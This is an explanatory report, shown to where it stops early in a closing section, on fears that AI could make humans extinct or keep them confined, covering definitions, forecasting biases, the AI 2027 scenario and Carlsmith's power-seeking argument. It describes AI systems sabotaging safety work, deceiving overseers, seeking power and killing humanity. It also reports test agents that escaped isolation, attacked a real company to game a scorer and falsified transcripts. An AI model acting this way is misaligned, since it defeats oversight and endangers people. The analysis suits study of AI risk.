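# Fear of human extinction from AI, and the argument that AI might keep humans confined

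## What people fear and how the feared outcomes differ

Fiction has explored the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity or permanently overpower it for about a century, and philosophers and computer scientists have argued about it in earnest since around 2000. Among people who take the idea seriously, many expect everyone to die, while some think machines might leave a few people alive under guard, which newspapers often compare to a zoo. Both fears made the news in the same week of September 2026.

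On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and gave his reasons on X. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. He accused both companies of racing toward AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives", as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In the line that spread furthest, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". By the next day the post had over 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

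Coxon was reporting what other people believe, and he said "could" without giving a probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction because they cannot outsmart people well enough to cause it, and Hubinger agreed, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Coxon worries about a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

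Sceptics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products look all-powerful. Coxon had less to gain from that than most insiders. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his equity vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. This makes that motive less likely in his case, but it doesn't show whether his colleagues' beliefs are well founded.

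Within two days of Coxon's posts, Daniel Kokotajlo raised a different possibility on Channel 4 News in Britain. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggested that AIs might leave some humans in "zoos" or "preserves". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Researcher Claims Humanity Will Be Placed in 'Zoos' for 'Scientific Purposes'* (2026) changed "might" to "will" and "some humans" to "humanity". The second change is more serious because, in the outcome Kokotajlo described, most people would not be kept in zoos and would presumably be dead.

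The image persisted nonetheless. At the end of October, a television review in The Irish Times, *The Future with Hannah Fry on BBC Two* (2026), ran under a headline about whether AI could do to people what people did to gorillas. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public unsettled, anxious and unsure what to do. Forlini is a journalist who covers the field every day, but she was giving her impression, not a measurement.

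### The terms

*Extinction* means the death of every human being, with no descendants. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known people to predict this outcome, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he means "literally everyone on the planet dying". A future in which people gradually change into a successor species over many generations would not count as extinction, because that species would be descended from humans. Machines that killed the people who made them would not count as descendants.

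*Disempowerment* is the permanent loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, whether or not people survive. *Subjugation* is disempowerment in which someone or something rules people, or makes them work, against their will. *Confinement* is subjugation in which the rulers hold people in a bounded place such as a reserve, a camp or their own homes.

An *existential catastrophe* is either extinction or an equally permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. The philosophers who popularised the term defined it broadly on purpose. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) included any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defined it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable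 dystopia. Both definitions require the loss to be permanent, and the number of deaths matters only insofar as it affects whether humanity can recover. A plague that killed half of humanity would not meet either definition if the survivors could rebuild.

Three more terms describe how these outcomes might come about. A *superintelligence* is an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. An AI is *misaligned* if its goals differ from those its developers intended. It need not hate anyone to cause harm; if it is powerful, a slightly wrong goal may be enough. A *takeover* happens when one or more AI systems gain control of the world and humans cannot reverse it. According to the introduction to Luisa Rodriguez's interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, recorded in September 2025, such control could mean a few artificial minds directing the robot armies, the information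 people see and the shape of civilisation, although nobody yet knows how to specify what those minds value.

An *instrumental reason* is a reason to do something because it helps with some other goal. A traveller who wants to reach Rome has an instrumental reason to buy a ticket, even if she has no interest in tickets. Much of the debate about AI and human survival concerns instrumental reasons, because an AI with no feelings about people could still have a reason to kill them or keep them confined.

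### Which outcomes include which

Confinement is a form of subjugation, which is a form of disempowerment. Extinction is also a form of disempowerment, because dead people cannot make decisions, but it is not subjugation or confinement, which both require living people. So a person cannot consistently predict that AI will kill every human and also keep some in zoos, unless the AI keeps them there first and kills them later.

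Human extinction is an existential catastrophe by definition. Some disempowerment is too, but people dispute how much, because they disagree about what makes humanity's future worth having. Those who think self-government is a large part of it will count nearly all disempowerment as existential catastrophe, while those who care mainly about how well lives go will first ask what the new rulers do.

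Four imagined cases test the definitions. In three of them, machines rule the whole world forever.

| Case | Extinction | Disempowerment | Confinement | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten thousand people live in a guarded reserve; everyone else is dead | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eight billion people live in comfort with no say in anything | No | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Machines run labour camps that hold all surviving humans | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
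| A government runs a labour camp and uses machines to do it | No | Only if its rule is worldwide and permanent | Only on the same condition | Only on the same condition |

The reserve is a version of Kokotajlo's zoo with ten thousand survivors, or about one person in 830,000 from a world population of 8.3 billion. It differs from extinction because the survivors could in principle have children, spread out and rebuild if the guards left, perhaps within a few thousand years. Still, almost anyone alive today would find the two outcomes indistinguishable, and it seems pedantic not to call the reserve extinction. On Ord's definition, the reserve is an existential catastrophe more because the survivors are confined than because billions of others die. Confinement also makes the survivors' position precarious, since they live only as long as their keepers want them to.

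Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe refers to intelligent life originating on Earth, which might include machines built there. If AIs confined humans but went on to build a civilisation of great value, with minds that could enjoy their existence, someone could argue from his definition that Earth's potential had survived even though humanity had lost its share. Few people who fear extinction would find much consolation in that, but it shows that "existential catastrophe" and "terrible for human beings" are different ideas, and that a person may care about one more than the other.

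The hardest case to classify is the one in which eight billion people are kept in comfort. Nobody has died, and most people might report that they are happy. Under the definitions used here, they have clearly lost the ability to decide their future, but they count as subjugated only if someone rules them against their will, and contented people may not object. Ord's classification includes dystopias that most of their inhabitants want, so this outcome could still be a dystopia even if people are content. Whether humanity has lost its potential seems to depend on what the rulers do over the following centuries. If they keep people comfortable for ever but prevent anything better, that potential is gone. If they run a flourishing and expanding civilisation on people's behalf, a reader of Bostrom could reasonably say that humanity's potential is intact, and a reader who values self-government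 could just as reasonably disagree.

How the machine-run labour camps are classified depends mostly on the assumption that they hold everyone. A single camp on an otherwise free planet would be an atrocity, but other people could still put an end to it. If the camps hold all survivors, no one is left to open them, and humanity is disempowered, subjugated and confined at once. Because humanity is still alive, a survey or forecast strictly about extinction would leave this outcome out. Many people would judge it worse than extinction, though the definitions do not rank the two.

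The government's camp doesn't require a takeover by AI, or even a misaligned AI. The machines may do exactly what their developers and owners intended. For the inmates, this case may differ only slightly from the previous one, but for humanity the difference is large, because other states exist, regimes fall, and people outside the camp can still act. That changes if one government or small group comes to rule the whole world irreversibly. Ord counts this as an existential catastrophe, a dystopia that a few people enforce on everyone else. This report also counts it as disempowerment of humanity at large, although a handful of humans would still make the decisions.

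### What an estimate of "doom" covers

These distinctions matter because people who give probabilities often do not say which outcome they mean, or their words change on the way to the public. Kokotajlo appeared on a British podcast in July 2026, and the episode was listed as The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026). The title gives a 70% chance of AI "going horribly wrong", but the description just below it gives the same 70% as the chance that AI leads to human extinction. A world with humans in preserves, like the one Kokotajlo described in September, would be included in the 70% under the first wording but not the second.

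Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who backed Coxon's warning, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In this report's terms, that is a takeover. It could end in extinction, in a reserve, or in some form of comfortable irrelevance, and the quoted words do not commit Christiano to any of these. Coxon gave separate dates for loss of control and extinction, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be "out of control already" by the end of 2027 and that everyone could be dead by the end of the decade. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which explicitly covers more than one outcome. Hubinger's figure is unusual because it applies to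 a single outcome over a stated period.

A vague prediction is also harder to test. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that the doomsday claims can't be proved or disproved, as scientific claims must be, Scripps News reported. Her objection is mostly that the claims don't explain in detail how AI would kill people. But it applies even more to a forecast that could come true in four different ways, because its author can switch to another when a critic attacks one.

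If "doom" covers both extinction and survival under AI rule, someone's probability of doom can stay the same while her probability of extinction changes. To use invented numbers, suppose she thinks an AI takeover has a 40% chance of happening, and that if it happens there is a 75% chance that the AIs leave nobody alive. Her probability of extinction by this route is 30% (0.40 × 0.75), and her probability that people survive under AI rule is the remaining 10%. If she then hears a good argument that AIs would want to keep a few humans, and lowers the 75% to 50%, each outcome has a probability of 20%. Her probability of doom is still 40%. An argument that takeover itself is more likely than she thought would instead raise the probabilities of both outcomes.

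An argument for one feared outcome can be an argument against another. If a ruling AI found human workers useful for its goals, labour camps would be more likely and extinction less likely, at least for as long as it needed the workers. If machines could do every job better and more cheaply, the AI would no longer need the camps, and it would have lost one of the few reasons it might have had to feed the people in them.

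## How to tell a plausible takeover path from a fictional one

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that AI could kill everyone. He wrote in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that when he explains the subject to people who are new to it, more than half the time their first response is to compare it to the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He rejects the comparison because he thinks people cannot learn what will happen from made-up events.

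Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, traced the mistake of treating fiction as evidence to two biases. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind (availability). They also let whatever they have just seen pull their estimates towards it, even when they know it is irrelevant (anchoring). In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 15 or 65 and then guessed the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median guess was 25 after the low number and 45 after the high one, and paying people for accuracy made no difference. Yudkowsky argued that a whole film should distort people's estimates more than a number on a wheel does. Journalists who bring up *The Terminator* in an article about AI treat it not as a prophecy but as something that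 has already happened once and so might well happen again.

That last step is Yudkowsky's own extrapolation, since the wheel experiment involved numbers, not films. It seems reasonable, but it is less well supported than the laboratory results he based it on.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, had already described a related problem he called good-story bias. If films and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories. He asked readers when they had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without another civilisation replacing it. That may be much more probable than a future in which heroes drive off an army of robots, but few people would pay to watch it. Bostrom offered this as a supposition, and he called research on risk perception "active but rather messy".

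In fiction, the machine hates people or wants to dominate them because a story needs a villain. It is strong enough to frighten an audience but careless enough to lose because the heroes need a fight they can win. A real takeover could happen without a villain, heroes or a winnable fight. Stories also need living characters, and prisoners in a camp or a zoo can still talk, plot and escape. Confinement may therefore feel more realistic than extinction partly because it is easier to write about.

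### Why a detailed story feels likelier than it is

The conjunction rule of probability theory is that two things cannot be more likely to happen together than either is alone: P(A and B) ≤ P(A). People often break this rule. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who had worried about discrimination and marched against nuclear power. They asked 88 students to rank several statements about her by probability, and 89% ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

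Professional forecasters made the same error. Yudkowsky recounted a test in which one group of analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would also suspend relations. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, even though its scenario included everything in the first. The invasion gave a reason for the break in relations, which made the whole sequence easier to believe.

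Adding details to a takeover story makes it less likely, even though the story becomes much easier to picture. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI systems take over the world this century. She then reads a story in which they do it with an engineered virus. She thinks half of all takeovers would use a virus, so the story so far has a probability of 10%. In the story, the virus lies dormant until the machines release a chemical trigger. She gives that detail a one in five chance, which lowers the probability to 2%. Drones then hunt down the people in bunkers. If she thinks that would happen half the time, the full story has a probability of 1%, a twentieth of what she gave to an AI takeover of any kind.

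None of this lowers the 20% she started with. Yudkowsky pointed out that extinction could happen in several ways, and that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will occur. Seven independent events with a 10% chance each will produce at least one about 52% of the time. People also tend to overestimate the chance that a plan will work when every step has to succeed. Seven independent steps with a 90% chance each will all succeed only about 48% of the time. He applied this to reassurance as well, since an argument that humanity is safe because five separate safeguards will all hold also requires everything to go right.

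A sceptic can fairly reply that any AI takeover requires several conditions to hold together. Somebody has to build a powerful enough system, its goals have to be wrong, and people have to fail to stop it in time. So counting the details in a story is less useful than finding out which ones the outcome depends on.

### Five tests

1. *Motive: does the AI have a reason that follows from a goal, without hatred?* Hatred needs an explanation of its own, and a writer who leaves it out has assumed the conclusion. Bostrom's example of a motive without hatred is a superintelligence that someone asks to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked.

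2. *Ability: does each step use an ability that exists, or a defined extension of one?* Without this limit, "superintelligent" can mean "able to do whatever the plot requires". The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would have to get much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. These are defined extensions, and Axios noted that AI agents have recently acted on their own and maliciously in ways that resemble them. Time travel is not on the list.

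3. *Upkeep: can the AI run its own power, chips and repairs?* Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and for now people supply all of them. An AI that killed those people too early would soon shut down too.

4. *Response: does the story let humans notice and respond?* People in danger of dying will usually do something about it if they find out. A plausible path gives them chances to find out and shows why they fail, or else explains why there was nothing to see. If everyone in the story simply stands around, the writer has made the AI look clever by making the humans stupid.

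5. *Removal: would the outcome still follow without the dramatic details?* This test comes straight from the conjunction rule. If the ending survives when the details go, a reader can forget the details and argue about the ending. If the ending depends on one of them, its probability can be no higher than that detail's.

A story can pass all five tests and still be improbable, because the tests only identify which parts are worth arguing about. The table shows the verdicts on two famous works of fiction and one forecast, and the reasons follow.

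| Test | *The Terminator* | "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | *AI 2027*, "race" ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Passes for the war, fails for the camps | Fails | Passes |
| Ability | Fails | Fails | Mostly passes |
| Upkeep | Asserted without explanation | Not explained | Passes |
| Response | Humans respond, and win too easily | Fails | Passes up to 2027, disputed afterwards |
| Removal | The nuclear war survives, the camps don't | Fails | The takeover survives, the extinction less surely |

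### Two works of fiction

In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), the American military puts a new computer network, Skynet, in charge of its defences. Skynet decides that all people are a threat, including those on its own side, and starts a nuclear war. Machines from automated factories hunt the survivors for decades, until John Connor teaches people to fight back and they win. As a last move, Skynet sends a killer robot back to 1984 to murder Connor's mother before he is born.

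Skynet's motive in The Terminator is fairly plausible. It attacks because people could threaten it, and a system with almost any goal might have the same reason to attack. Putting a computer in charge of nuclear weapons is also a clear extension of what militaries could do. Skynet's survival after the war is much less plausible, because the war would wreck the power stations, mines and chip plants it depends on, yet the film's automated factories keep running.

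In *The Terminator*, the fighting is the clearest example of the plot serving the writer's needs. A network that nearly wiped out humanity in one stroke goes on to lose a ground war to people with rifles and home-made bombs, because the story needs a resistance. Without the time travel, the metal skeletons and the hero, the film is about a military that trusts its nuclear weapons to software and is destroyed as a result. That possibility is frightening, and the software would need very little intelligence to bring it about.

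In *The Terminator*, a soldier from the future says that machines rounded up most of the survivors for "orderly disposal" and kept some alive to load the bodies. These are extermination camps, where confinement is a step towards extinction and the only work mentioned is helping with the killing. It is hard to see why a machine would move people, guard them and feed the ones who work when the robots that found them could have killed them on the spot. Human regimes built camps for reasons that included secrecy, a shortage of guards and a demand for forced labour, but none of these obviously applies to Skynet. The camps do serve the plot, because they give Connor's fighters something to storm. A different AI might want human workers, but the film is no reason to think so.

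In Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), military computers built for a world war link up, become conscious and kill everyone except four men and one woman. The resulting machine, AM, has kept the five alive underground for 109 years to torture them. It hates humanity for giving it a mind but no way to wander, wonder or belong. Near the end, two of the captives carry out mercy killings that leave only one man alive. AM turns him into a soft, mouthless creature that cannot harm itself.

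The story fails the motive test, as Ellison surely intended, since AM's hatred is his subject. He also doesn't explain how AM stops its captives from ageing, reshapes their bodies, or powers and repairs machinery that fills the inside of the planet. The rest of humanity dies in a few lines without a chance to respond. Without the hatred, AM has no reason to keep five people alive, and the outcome is ordinary extinction. Anyone who fears eternal torture by a machine therefore needs an argument from outside the story for why it would want to hurt people. One might be that the AI is controlled by cruel humans who want it to.

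### The "race" ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, might build superintelligence by using AI systems to speed up AI research. Training gives one of its later models, Agent-4, drives to do research and gain power instead of the principles the company wrote for it. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their safety work, and a whistleblower leaks their memo about it to the *New York Times*. A committee from the company and the government has to decide whether to keep using the model while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The scenario splits into two endings here, and in the "race" ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it.

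Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to politicians and generals. By the end of 2028, the factories it manages produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, strike a bargain that humans mistake for a peace treaty, and a joint successor called Consensus-1 replaces them. People live in luxury for a while, but by 2030 the robot economy needs the land they live on.

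In the middle of that year, Consensus-1 releases a dozen "quiet-spreading biological weapons" in major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines. Robots scan the victims' brains and store copies "for future study or revival". Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors wrote in a note that this arguably means only a few people actually died, then repeated the word "arguably".

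In AI 2027, Kokotajlo's best-known scenario, no humans are left to confine. By 2035, the reshaped Earth does contain "bioengineered human-like creatures", which are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They sit in office-like rooms all day, view readouts of what is going on and excitedly approve of everything. Because corgis descend from wolves, a reader could ask whether these creatures count as human descendants and whether this is extinction at all. AI 2027 evidently treats it as extinction, since it calls the stored genomes and brain scans the "sole surviving artifacts of an earlier era". The zoos and preserves that Kokotajlo mentioned on British television in September 2026 are a different outcome.

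In AI 2027, Consensus-1 acts without hatred. It finds people "too much of an impediment" to its building work, much as a developer might regard a wood. The weak point is that a system with even a slight concern for people could build elsewhere. AI 2027 acknowledges this in its notes, which call it "quite plausible" that Agent-4 would care about human well-being to some extent, and add that an AI that considered Earth special could take its materials from Mercury and the asteroids.

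Most of the abilities in AI 2027 are extensions of real ones, and the scenario usually defines how far it extends them. It deliberately doesn't give Agent-5 the power to talk anyone into anything, and says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. To justify the speed of the robot boom, AI 2027 compares it with the conversion of car factories to tanks and planes in the Second World War, and assumes that superintelligent managers could do it about five times faster. It also estimates that Tesla's Shanghai factory produces more than its own weight in cars each year. The brain scans are an exception, because nobody can record a whole human brain in a way that would allow revival, and robots in the scenario do it for billions of corpses.

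The most convincing part of the takeover in AI 2027 is that the AI waits until it no longer depends on humans, as a careful machine would. Agent-5 could attempt a coup at the end of 2027 but decides against it, because humans could still probably pull the plug. According to the scenario's notes, humans also still lead in physical capabilities and have access to nuclear weapons. The early robot economy depends on human suppliers and mines. The killing does not begin until about two and a half years later, when the robot economy no longer needs either.

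Humans in the scenario do notice the danger. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. They lose because the evidence is circumstantial and the rival is close, which is a familiar way for a committee to fail. The scenario describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of control, and almost nothing anyone does after that makes any difference.

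A short summary on the *AI 2027* website carries out part of the removal test by leaving out the drones, the spray and the office creatures. In the summary, the AI waits until it has enough robots, then releases a bioweapon and kills all humans. The bioweapon could be removed as well, because a system that controls the armies, the factories and the news has many ways to get rid of people. But human extinction in this scenario depends on the premise that the AI wants to get rid of them. Without that premise, the scenario still ends in takeover and the permanent disempowerment of humanity, but people might survive.

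### Whether forecasters' scenarios are fiction too

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of AI companies, has dismissed Kokotajlo's more dire scenarios as speculative fiction, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*. He has a point about *AI 2027*, which has characters, cliffhangers and a twist, and which the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote to make it more engaging. These devices make the scenario more readable, but they also make it feel more probable than it is. Under the conjunction rule, the whole story can be no more likely than its least likely event, and the chance that events follow it from start to finish is practically zero.

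The authors know this. They called their forecast "one of many possible futures" and compared their task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. Some readers took it as a firmer prediction. Cityview's *We will all be dead by 2030* (2025), an article in a local Iowa paper, took its headline from the race ending and said the forecast "predicts" that outcome, although the authors had written a second ending in which people keep control. The authors later added a warning that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

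AI 2027 differs from a film in how its writers reached the ending. They say they did not aim for a particular one. They wrote each period by asking what would happen next, then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the happier ending, in which humans stay in charge, afterwards, and found it harder because they were trying to steer a difficult situation towards a good result. By their account, that ending owes more to storytelling, if either does. Outsiders have only their word for this, but the steps are written down, so readers can identify the first one that looks wrong. The writers also offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

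Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected mainly to the scenario's ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argued that it gives one side highly advanced technology and leaves everyone else with the defences of 2025. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he reasoned, the second-strongest can surely fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. People might even wear devices that make and inject treatments for new infections on the spot. He thought a biological war waged by AI would still be extremely dangerous, but quite unlikely to wipe people out as neatly as in the scenario.

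In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) accepted that defenders with a capable AI of their own could block any particular method of attack, but he doubted that they would have one. In the race ending, every superintelligence is misaligned, so people would be asking the systems planning the attack to design the filters and the wearable devices, and those systems could quietly do the work badly. Even if a rival company built a trustworthy AI, he feared that making it trustworthy would put it more than three months behind, and that a six-month gap would be fatal.

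Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, was less sure that sabotage would go unseen. He argued that OpenBrain's employees don't want to die, so they could ask human experts for the fifty most promising defences and compare that list with the AI's. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo replied that some employees would draw the right conclusion but would never convince enough of their colleagues, because an AI that is hiding something looks much like one that merely has different priorities. Davidson conceded that a company in a race would probably not go to the trouble.

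The dispute depends much less on biology than on whether anyone will have a powerful AI that is really on their side. If someone does, Buterin's defences are plausible and the race ending fails the response test. If not, better air filters won't help much. Kokotajlo conceded that what really happens would probably be "a lot less... clean" than *AI 2027* describes, perhaps a messy war, and that he and his co-authors had been under pressure to keep the scenario simple and short. He still thought humanity's position would be grim. But a messy war could leave people alive, at least for a time, in places nobody bothered to clear, and the killing in the scenario is tidy partly because the text had to be short. *AI 2027* makes a stronger case that humans could lose control than that they would all die.

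### Rejecting an idea because it was in a film

It is equally a mistake to reject an idea because a film used it. H. G. Wells complained in "The Extinction of Man" (1897) that if a writer put a sober probability into a story, every reviewer in London would call the theme utterly impossible. The modern version is to dismiss an idea as "just *The Terminator*". Screenwriters pick ideas because they are exciting, and some of those ideas are true, so an idea's appearance in a film is not evidence for or against it.

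*AI 2027* argues in its notes that the past decade is full of things that sounded like science fiction until they happened. The language models of 2022 would have seemed like science fiction in 2012, as would the autonomous agents of 2026 in 2022. This is a good answer to people who think that sounding like science fiction counts against a forecast. But it gives little support to any particular forecast, since most of what science fiction has imagined has not come true.

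In *Making History Available*, Yudkowsky described another mistake, the inverse of learning from fiction, in which people aren't moved enough by things that really happened. A reader who sets aside *The Terminator* still has real cases to consider, such as species that died out because people wanted their land. If a film has raised her estimate of the chance that machines will put people in camps, she should lower it only to what it would have been without the film. Bostrom thought that estimates for sudden extinction, which hardly any films depict, might need to be raised.

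## The argument from loss of control to extinction

The argument that AI will kill everyone has two stages. In the first, people build capable AI systems with the wrong goals and permanently lose control of the world to them, and in the second, everyone dies. Each stage needs its own justification, and researchers have worked out the case for the first in much more detail.

### From misaligned systems to disempowerment

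The best-known step-by-step version of the first stage is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith focused on systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They also understand, with reasonable accuracy, what they could gain from power over people.

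Money, computing capacity and freedom from interference would help with almost any objective, so such a system has an instrumental reason to acquire them and to stop people from taking them away, even if it doesn't value power for its own sake. Carlsmith contrasted this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people cleaning it up.

He put less weight on the popular comparison with apes, which holds that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because they are cleverer than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can choose how they build and train AI.

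His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. He gave each one a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all six are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a cost they can afford | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
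| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers practically all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

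Premises three and five lower the total the most. On premise three, Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a useful system that would never seek power in unintended ways. But developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it meets, and they can restrict its abilities and surroundings as well as shape its goals. He was also unsure how often a dangerous system would look safe enough to release. It might pretend to be aligned, but only if it had a reason to want to be released, and testers would be looking for such deception. A company might also release a system it had doubts about because the system was profitable and competitors were close.

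The trillion dollars of damage in premise five is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and far less serious than the end of human self-government. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first, and thought they might lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led countries like the United States to cut back on nuclear power. These corrections could fail if AI improved too fast for people to learn from their mistakes, or if safer systems were more expensive or less capable than riskier ones. Misaligned systems might also behave well for years, until open resistance was worth the risk.

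Carlsmith admitted that he hadn't thought much about premise six. It would be false if intelligent systems tended to arrive at good goals by themselves, because losing power to them might then not be so bad. He doubted that they would. If a programmer builds a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not lead it to conclude that it should win.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. He didn't claim much precision for either figure. When he tried low and high guesses for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

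Dividing an argument into more steps tends to make its conclusion look less likely, because people hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%. Carlsmith tried to correct for this by regrouping his six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He conceded that the check was weak because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also pointed out that a catastrophe could happen even if a premise were false, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. On the other hand, he warned that his estimate might be too high because most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

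The first two premises look less doubtful now than they did in 2021, because companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. A reader who treats both as certain would get about 10% by multiplying Carlsmith's other four probabilities.

None of these numbers is a probability of extinction. Carlsmith's argument ends with disempowerment, which he calls a catastrophe because of what humanity loses, whether or not anyone dies. He wrote that an AI might disempower people through widespread destruction, or even extinction, but that it might instead rely mainly on peaceful means, such as selling goods and services that people want. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) likewise makes one claim about permanent disempowerment and another about whether it would be an existential catastrophe.

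### What AI agents did in July 2026

An incident in July 2026 provided some evidence about the first stage. OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking exercises and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. They did so even though they wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do and how they behave.

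METR's investigators concluded that the hundreds of agents that attacked the company were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. The agents already had a shortcut to the answers, but they expected the scorer to reject any answer they hadn't reached in the intended way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

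The agents hacked, coordinated and concealed what they were doing in order to pass a test. This supports the claim that a system can have an instrumental reason to do harm, even when its goal is ordinary. All three behaviors are on Carlsmith's list of ways a system might gain power. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

But nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents wanted lasting power over people, or anything beyond a passing score. Their readiness to hack is also less surprising than it would be in an office assistant, because they were doing a hacking exercise. The incident caused far less damage than the trillion dollars in premise four, and it is not evidence of whether a system that did gain power would kill anyone.

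The investigation was also limited. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse the large volume of text. Redwood Research, whose researcher took part, noted that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, an activity the investigators had not agreed to examine. These limits meant that they could describe the behaviour better than they could explain its origin.

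Before the attack, METR had already recorded 44 cases of agents defying their users, escaping from test environments or fabricating results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An agent that cheats and hides it has shown some of the abilities that a takeover would require, but it still depends on people for electricity.

### Three reasons everyone might die

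Humanity could lose power to AI and still survive, so extinction would require a further cause. An AI might kill people because they are rivals, as a side effect of destroying their habitat for other purposes, or because killing them is one of its goals.

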